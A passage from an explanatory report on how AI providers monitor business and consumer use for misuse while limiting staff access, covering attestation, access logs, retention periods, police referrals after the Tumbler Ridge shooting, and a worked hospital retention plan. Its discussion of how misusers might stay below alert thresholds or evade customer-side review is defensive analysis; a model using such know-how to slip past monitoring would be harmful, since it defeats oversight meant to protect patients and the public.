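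Attestation may not also cover the safety monitoring. OpenAI's August preview of Private Safety Processing described encryption and restricted signals but didn't mention attestation. If the deployed monitor runs without it, the hospital has to take OpenAI's word that the software reading its records sends out only a category and a severity.

### A record of who has looked

If a provider's staff can still read text, the provider can at least give the customer a log of when they do. Anthropic's Access Transparency provides such a log. If a reviewer at Anthropic opens Osei's request, the hospital receives an entry within two business days. The entry includes the time, the reviewer's department, a reason such as "safety review" and the ID of the message, but not the reviewer's name. The hospital can find out that the message concerned Tomasz only if it stored the ID with its own record of the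 request.

A log is of little use if the company keeping it can secretly remove an embarrassing entry, so Anthropic is testing a tamper-evident version that the customer can check independently. In such logs, software usually computes a hash of each entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until one hash represents the whole log. The company signs that last hash, and the customer keeps a copy. Changing or deleting any old entry would change the last hash, so the customer would notice. Checking that an entry is in a log of 1,024 requires only ten other hashes, because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes.

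This shows that Anthropic hasn't altered the entries it recorded, but it can't show that Anthropic recorded every view. Anthropic states that its internal tools create an entry whenever someone uses them to look at covered text, but an engineer who reached the database by another route might leave no trace. An outside auditor would have to look for such routes.

The service doesn't record automated reading, so an empty log means only that nobody at Anthropic has viewed the text. It covers requests through Anthropic's API and some uses of its coding tool, Claude Code, but not the Claude chat app, even for businesses, or Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. If Osei's hospital had bought chat accounts for its doctors instead of building its own assistant, it would get no log entries.

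### Software that reads can also reveal

The monitoring software in these systems has to read the text, and whoever controls the software controls what it reports. 凤凰网 describes the systems as replacing a promise not to look with a design that makes looking impossible, which may become true for staff but not for the software.

A small signal limits how much can leak at one time. If a monitor has 20 categories and five levels of severity, each signal has one of 100 possible values, which is less than seven bits of information, compared with thousands in Osei's letter. But someone who could add categories freely might create one for conversations that mention Huntington's disease and another for patients from Hollin Bridge. Two alerts on the same record would then reveal the main facts about Tomasz without including any text from the letter.

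The provider could prevent this by publishing the list of categories and agreeing to tell customers before changing it. Attestation would then let customers confirm that the monitor uses the published list. OpenAI calls its signals narrowly defined, which is the right aim, but customers need the actual list to judge whether they are.

### When the customer is the suspect

Customer review works well against a thief who uses the hospital's stolen key, because the hospital is the victim and knows better than Anthropic what its doctors normally do. When Osei's account opens sixty charts in a night, a colleague can check the rota. Customer review is much weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, as with the platform for life-science researchers that used ZDR to hide its requests from Anthropic, because an alert would have warned the platform's operators to be more careful.

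OpenAI has a partial answer, because it receives the category and severity of each alert and can restrict an account without the customer's agreement. But the category and severity give it little to judge by. If ten of 10,000 customers were malicious, and the alerts caught nine of them but also flagged 1% of the honest ones, OpenAI would have about 109 flagged customers, of whom only one in 12 was malicious. It could ask all of them to explain, but the malicious ones would choose what to show.

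OpenAI could place those customers under Safety Retention and let its staff read what the classifiers flagged from then on. But it has to give written notice first, which would warn a guilty customer, who could then stop or move to another account.

Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether it receives a copy of the flags that EFS sends to customers. But it selects which customers may use the system, and a known bank is less likely to run a criminal campaign than an unknown company. For customers with temporary ZDR, Anthropic also continues to use its real-time classifiers and can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. These measures should deter an established company that wants to keep its access, but they are less likely to deter a group that expects to lose every account it opens.

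### Work and legal risk for the customer

Gogia argues that ZDR moves the burden of investigation without removing it. The hospital needs someone available to read alerts, including at night and at weekends. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer's cloud company charges to store the data and each time Anthropic's software reads it. Those charges would probably be far smaller than reviewers' salaries, because text takes up little space.

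The monitoring records may not be enough for an investigation. Gogia points out that Private Safety Processing detects misuse but doesn't give a business a full forensic record. OpenAI's system stores only selected exchanges, and an agent's earlier steps may not be among them. Convective reports that OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record when the customer also uses its own key. If decryption needs both keys, the hospital can't open the record by itself either. OpenAI tells customers to investigate with information from their own systems, so a careful hospital may end up with two copies of Tomasz's letter, one for OpenAI's monitor and one for the hospital's investigators.

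A hospital that had plain ZDR also acquires a log it didn't have before. A patient who sues the hospital could ask a court for those records, and the hospital couldn't reply that nobody had kept them. Ania Wierzba could ask the hospital to erase what they contain about her. The hospital would then have to find her details in encrypted text and reconcile her request with OpenAI's rule against deleting records early. The Stack reports that EFS customers store the data under their own retention policies, which should give the hospital more freedom. However, Anthropic's software still needs the records to be kept long enough to find patterns that develop slowly.

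The trade may still be worth it. The hospital already holds Tomasz's medical record and has staff who may lawfully read it, so another copy there probably adds less risk than a copy at an AI company that serves thousands of other organisations. For a small business with no security team, keeping the copy at the AI company could be less risky.

### Consumer accounts

None of this protects people with personal accounts. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Private Safety Processing is only for eligible API and enterprise customers, not for users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. The Next Web adds that ZDR never applied to those plans. Anthropic's consumer plans also keep their ordinary retention rules. If Ania asks a chatbot at home about the test she decided against, she gets less protection than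 her father does when Osei asks about his letter at work.

The business designs would be hard to copy directly for consumers like Ania. She has no cloud storage account for monitoring records, and if she were the suspect, she would be reviewing alerts about herself. But consumers could benefit from a design in which the provider stores encrypted text, attested software reads it, and staff see it only after a serious alert. The leader of OpenAI's Private Inference project calls the business test a first step toward "private intelligence for everyone", so OpenAI may eventually extend at least that part of the design to consumers.

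### Testing whether the monitors work

There appear to be no published figures for how much misuse either new system catches, how often it raises false alarms, or how much it misses because staff can't read the text. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes Anthropic's description of EFS as "state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use", but customers can't check this without such figures. The companies have reason to withhold some details, since an attacker who knew the alert threshold could stay just below it. Publishing a detection rate for a set of staged attacks would reveal much less.

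OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Their work could produce the first independent evidence on Private Safety Processing if they examine it and OpenAI publishes the findings.

A large customer could also run its own test with the provider's permission. The hospital might stage 20 harmless imitations of slow attacks, each spread over several accounts and weeks, and count how many trigger an alert. If 12 did, the measured rate would be 60%, but with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Several hospitals could narrow that range by pooling their results. They should also stage ordinary busy periods to see how often a doctor covering for two sick colleagues triggers the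 same alert.

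## Setting retention periods and human access, with a worked plan

A hospital that lets only software read its records still has to decide when to delete them and who may open one after the software flags it. The large AI companies have made these decisions for their own logs and publish some of these policies.

### What the main providers keep

The periods in the table come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (which covers consumer plans) and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and API documentation, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The dates show when each version was online.

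| Service and date | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed content | Classifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans, July 2026 | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
| Claude for business, June 2026 | API: up to 30 days. Saved chats: until deletion, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
| ChatGPT, November 2026 | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days. Temporary chats: up to 30 days | Not stated | Not stated |
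| OpenAI API, November 2026 | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs | No separate period | Up to 30 days, in the same logs |
| Gemini Apps, May 2026 | 18 months unless the user changes it. Temporary chats, or with Keep Activity off: 72 hours | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed the chat | Not stated |

Some data is kept under different rules. If a Claude user allows training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy of the chats for up to five years. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for business customers with zero data retention. Companies that buy ChatGPT for their staff can set their own retention period, but according to the app's listing on Slack, the minimum is 90 days.

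When a user deletes a chat, Google keeps any copy that a person has already reviewed. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, which hides who wrote them but means the user can't have them erased later. If Ania Wierzba had typed her father's name into the chat, the name could remain in that copy for three years.

Google and OpenAI both cite safety as a reason for keeping temporary chats, but OpenAI may keep them ten times as long. Neither has published figures showing what a company can detect with the extra 27 days. Retention periods also change. In July 2024, Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data* listed seven years for safety scores across all products, whether or not the conversation was flagged, and ten years for feedback. Anthropic now applies the seven years only to flagged conversations and keeps feedback for five.

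Nearly every retention period has an exception with no end date. OpenAI can keep API logs beyond 30 days if this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". Anthropic can keep chats "as necessary to combat violations of our Usage Policy", and Google can keep some data for "legitimate business or legal purposes". OpenAI also exempts ChatGPT conversations from deletion if it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. Users can't tell from this wording whether an exception affects one chat in a million or one in ten. King and colleagues had to consult at least six policies for OpenAI alone, so even finding all the wording takes effort.

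A hospital can write a tighter exception by naming the person who may extend a retention period and having each extension end on a set date unless that person renews it.

### Calculating how much a log holds

Once a log has been running for longer than its retention window, its size follows a simple formula:

records held = records per day × days kept

Suppose the assistant that Dr Osei uses has spread to every department of a large hospital group and now has 10,000 conversations a day. Its classifiers flag 0.5% of them, or 50 a day.

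| Rule | Calculation | Conversations held |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for two years | 10,000 × 730 | 7,300,000 |
| Keep everything for 30 days and flagged conversations for two years | 10,000 × 30 + 50 × 700 | 335,000 |
| The same, but only if a reviewer confirms the flag (5 a day) | 10,000 × 30 + 5 × 700 | 303,500 |

The second rule holds about 4.6% as many conversations as the first. The calculation uses 700 days for flagged conversations because the 30-day log already includes their first 30 days.

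Most of the flagged conversations would probably be innocent. If one conversation in 10,000 involved real misuse, there would be one such conversation a day, and at least 49 of the 50 daily flags would be false alarms. At least 34,300 of the 35,000 conversations in the long-term store would then be harmless. They would also be unusually sensitive, since classifiers look for talk of overdoses or violence. Under the third rule, a reviewer checks each flag within 30 days, and wrongly flagged conversations expire on the same schedule as unflagged ones. At five minutes per flag, the reviews would take about four hours a day.

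A change to a classifier can also lengthen retention without anyone deciding to. If engineers made the classifiers more sensitive and the flagged share rose to 5%, the formula gives 650,000 conversations stored under the second rule, more than half of them older than 30 days.

Backups can keep text after it is deleted from the main log. OpenAI's backups may keep deleted ChatGPT library files for up to 30 additional days. If the hospital's backups did the same with its log, it would hold 600,000 recent conversations instead of 300,000. To avoid this, the hospital could encrypt each day's text with a separate key and destroy the key on day 30, which would make every copy unreadable, including those in backups. But losing a key by accident would also destroy that day's evidence.

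### When a person may read a conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT conversations. Classifiers, blocklists and other software flag a conversation or an account. A trained reviewer reads the flagged text and the conversation around it, and considers any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. In cases passed on, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if there is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban. OpenAI doesn't promise to tell users when a reviewer has read their conversation and found it harmless.

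Google's reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats to look for poor or inaccurate answers as well as harmful ones. Users can stop reviewers from reading their future chats for product improvement by turning off the Keep Activity setting, but reviewers may still read chats for safety. For its most capable models, Anthropic blocks all staff from reading retained text by default and allows access only through a controlled process, for example after a flag.

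In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI, argued that conversations with AI deserve the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. He would allow exceptions for threats to life, plans to harm others and dangers to society as a whole. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor may notice a threat while treating someone, whereas OpenAI's software scans its users' conversations for threats.

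The hospital could use these rules:

| Reason for reading | Reader | What the reader can open | When the doctor learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected account misuse | Trained reviewer from another department | Flagged passages first, with a code in place of the doctor's name | When the case closes, or before any lasting restriction |
| Reported clinical error | Patient-safety investigator | The whole conversation and the chart | Before the investigator opens it |
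| Search for unknown failures | Analyst | A redacted sample | From the general notice about logging |
| Threat to someone's life | Senior clinician on call | The whole conversation | At once, unless that would increase the danger |

Every time someone opens a conversation, the system should record their name, the time, the reason and the decision. A different department should hold that record, since reviewers could otherwise delete evidence of their own snooping. A reviewer who usually opens 50 conversations a day would have to explain opening 300 in one day.

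A monthly message could list each time someone had read Osei's conversations, including when the reviewer found nothing wrong. This would discourage idle reading and would take little effort. The message could also warn a thief, so the head of investigations should be able to delay it for up to 90 days by signing a written reason. Tomasz Wierzba wouldn't get the message because he has no account. He can ask to see the list of people who have opened his medical record, so the hospital could add the reviewer to that list instead.

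### Tumbler Ridge

A reviewer's hardest decision is whether to call the police. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*, an attacker killed eight people, including children and an educator, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

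OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered banning it and referring it to the police. They closed the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for telling the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's campaign page against the company, states that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police, but OpenAI's leadership decided against it. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting.

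Keeping everyone's chats for longer would not have changed the June decision. The software had found the account and people had reviewed it, so the decision depended on the threshold for referral. Nobody can know whether an earlier referral would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but it discovered the attacker's second account only after the police had named him or her. An operator can often match a new account to a banned one by telephone number, device or payment card, so it could keep those details for the few people it bans for violence.

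The attacker's chats became important after the attack. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the provincial attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the chats. Chats from a confirmed case can remain relevant for years, which is a good reason to store them separately from the ordinary log and decide in advance who may have them.

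OpenAI has changed its rules in several stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Some months before O'Leary's letter | Outside experts helped OpenAI revise its referral criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time |
| February 2026 | OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, regular checks of its automated thresholds and referrals to local support |
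| April 2026 | It published an account of its review and referral process |
| July 2026 | It began alerting parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence |
| October 2026 | It announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats fixated on violence, and that repeated cases could lead to a temporary suspension |

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found it today. The criteria seem to have changed after the ban but before the attack, though the letter gives no exact date. If so, applying the new criteria to accounts banned in the previous year might have alerted the police to this one in time. O'Leary doesn't mention such a review. An operator that lowers its threshold should review the serious cases it still holds, which it can do only if it has kept the text.

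### The cost of a mistaken referral

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes what followed one report. OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities accused the man of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

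Nobody has shown that this referral was a mistake, and it may have saved a child. But the lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. The replies might show that the man was using ChatGPT to write a story, or that it had warned him and he had persisted. A referral should include both sides of the conversation, so a log that keeps prompts and deletes outputs could harm a suspect as well as an investigation.

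False reports can also do harm without an arrest. Edelson recounts that OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. A short, careful visit is much less harmful than a shooting, so a threshold that sends officers to many harmless people could still be justified. Such a threshold is harder to justify if the visits lead to weeks in custody.

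OpenAI still reports very few people. If ChatGPT still had the 700 million users that King and colleagues cite for August 2025, the 200 referrals would amount to about one user in 3.5 million during the quarter. A process that wrongly reported just one user in 100,000 would produce 7,000 false reports. Suppose one user in a million were planning an attack and the process found 80% of them. It would then report 560 real cases alongside the 7,000 false ones, so only about 7% of the people the police visited would be planning an attack.

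In the first half of 2026, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI made more referrals of its own in the following three months than the total of those requests. It also sent the US national centre 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of the year, or about 700 a day.

None of these figures shows how often OpenAI's referrals are right. Rijo points out that the company didn't state how many led to arrests, which countries received them or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't listed the figures it will include. The most useful figures would be the numbers of conversations flagged, read, escalated and referred, with the outcome of each referral where the police disclose it.

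The hospital needs a different rule because most threats in its log will be second-hand. If Osei writes that a patient has threatened his brother, the danger comes from the patient, and Osei probably knows more about it than a reviewer does. The alert should go to the senior clinician on call, who speaks to Osei and follows the hospital's existing procedure for threats. If Osei can't be reached and someone's life appears to be in immediate danger, that clinician can call the police without waiting, but the software should never contact the police by itself.

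### The hospital's plan

The plan below assumes 10,000 conversations a day. In 500 of them, the assistant acts as an agent and does something outside the conversation, such as sending an email or changing a record.

| Treatment | Data | Kept for | Monitoring task it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | Event entry with the time, system version, coded user, tool used, whether the right record was opened and whether the doctor edited the draft | Six months | Discovering unknown failures, because the entry contains no wording |
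| Encrypted | Full text of every conversation, with a new key each day | 30 days | Reconstructing incidents that come to light later |
| Encrypted | Full text and tool results of the 500 agent runs | 90 days | The same, after 90 days |
| Scored | Daily subtotals for each user and type of request | 90 days | Detecting slow patterns, unusual combinations and misuse split across accounts |
| Redacted | Weekly sample of 500 conversations, with consistent codes for people | Until analysts have studied it, at most 30 days | Discovering failures that depend on who someone is |
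| Aggregated | Descriptions of groups with at least 50 conversations and 20 doctors | Five years | Discovering rare failures |
| Encrypted separately | Confirmed misuse and clinical incidents | Two years, or until an open inquiry or appeal ends | Hearing appeals that arrive after that |
| Deleted before storage | Passwords and access tokens, replaced with codes | Not kept | Reconstructing an incident that depends on the exact password or token |

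Real-time blocking isn't in the last column because the software checks each request before the hospital stores anything. The software also computes the scores from the original text, so redaction errors don't affect them. The codes for access tokens still show when two sessions used the same stolen token, but a thief can't use the codes to log in.

The six-month retention period for event entries matches the minimum in the EU's AI Act, which will apply if the assistant counts as high-risk. At 10,000 entries a day, the hospital would hold about 1.8 million, none containing a diagnosis or a telephone number.

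For conversation text, the formula gives 300,000 from the last 30 days, 30,000 more from agent runs (500 × 60) and 3,500 confirmed cases (5 × 700). The total of 333,500 is slightly below the 335,000 under the simpler rule that keeps every flagged conversation for two years. Because reviewers clear the false alarms, the hospital can keep three months of the agent's actions without holding more text.

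Having more conversations also makes aggregation more useful. A group of 50 is one in 6,000 of a month's 300,000 conversations, so a fairly uncommon fault could appear in the summaries if its conversations ended up in the same group. Requiring 20 doctors prevents one curious colleague from planting 49 requests to expose the fiftieth. The hospital adds differentially private noise only to figures it publishes, because the same noise would prevent its monitor from identifying a stolen account.

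If the supplier also needs to scan past requests, the hospital could let it scan the encrypted log in the hospital's own storage, which avoids a second full copy. The contract should still state how long the supplier keeps scores and flagged text.

Osei's exchange of 14 October shows the effect. The hospital destroys that day's key on 13 November, and with it the prompt, the draft letter, Ania's telephone number and her decision about the genetic test. The event entry remains until April 2027. If the family complains on 1 December that the letter gave the wrong dose, the hospital can still see that the assistant opened the right record and that Osei edited the draft. It also has the final letter, which is part of Tomasz's medical record. But it can no longer tell whether the assistant or Osei introduced the mistake.

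That is a real loss, and the hospital might reduce it by keeping only the draft's medication list for six months. But a list of drugs linked to a patient's chart is still health data, and the GDPR would require the hospital to justify keeping it.

### Checks that show when the plan is failing

A retention policy can fail for months before anyone notices. An engineer may copy the log to test a new feature, or a nightly deletion program may stop after an update. Four checks can reveal most such failures, if someone outside the team that runs the log does them.

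**Canary identifiers** are invented names, telephone numbers and record numbers that the hospital puts into test conversations and then looks for elsewhere. Suppose it plants 600 in a month, some without a label such as "Tel." and some with Polish or Bengali names. If the redaction tool removes 588, its recall on the canaries is 98%. None of the 600 should appear in group descriptions or alerts to the supplier. The hospital can also plant working telephone numbers and email addresses that belong to its security team. If a stranger contacts one, somebody has probably leaked or stolen the log. The test conversations must not use live charts, because a doctor might mistake an invented patient for a real one.

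**Deletion audits** look for records that should have been deleted. Each week, the auditor picks 100 expired conversations and searches for them in the main database, the search index, the backups, analysts' files and the supplier's systems. The hospital has to give the auditor a few distinctive phrases from each conversation before deleting it, because a copied file may lack the conversation's ID. The auditor can use phrases from the canaries without exposing a real patient.

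A quicker test is to compare the number of ordinary conversations in the log with the roughly 300,000 expected from the stock formula. If the log holds 420,000, about 12 days of deletions are overdue. A count well below 300,000 may mean that the program is deleting evidence too early. Records under a court order need a separate check in case the program deletes them on the usual date.

**Re-identification tests** should cover both the redacted sample and the group descriptions, using a current model and the information a clerk would have. Testing twice a year is probably enough for text the hospital deletes within 30 days, with an extra test whenever it changes the redaction tool. The hospital should decide beforehand what result would make it act. For example, if a tester can name more than 1% of patients in the sample, analysts might lose access until engineers have removed more detail.

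**Missed-incident reviews** start from harm that the monitor didn't report but someone else did, for example in a patient's complaint or a call from the police. The reviewer traces what happened to the relevant records.

| What happened | What to change |
|---|---|
| The system never recorded the event | Add that event to the log |
| The hospital deleted the record before anyone complained | Consider a longer window for that kind of record |
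| The classifier didn't flag it | Retrain the classifier or add a category |
| A reviewer read it and took no further action | Change the threshold or the reviewers' training |
| A banned user returned through another account | Improve the matching of accounts |

Tumbler Ridge would belong in the last two rows, and neither calls for keeping more conversations from ordinary users.

These reviews can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents nobody found. Suppose the classifier finds 40 incidents in a year, staff and patients report 20, and 10 are on both lists. The classifier caught half of the reported incidents, so if it catches half of all incidents, there were about 80. The two lists together contain 50, which leaves about 30 undiscovered. This assumes that the classifier and the people reporting find incidents independently. But obvious mistakes are more likely to appear on both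 lists, so the true number is probably higher.

The hospital can use the reviews to estimate what it would gain from keeping logs longer. Suppose 16 of the 20 reported incidents came to light within 30 days, another three within 90 days and one after that. Keeping all text for 90 days would triple the ordinary log to 900,000 conversations and preserve the full record of three more incidents a year. If two of those three involved agent runs, the plan already covers them by keeping an extra 30,000 conversations. The hospital would therefore be storing another 570,000 conversations to help with one incident a year. It might still decide to do so if that incident had killed a patient, but it could first try keeping only the conversations about the drug or procedure involved.
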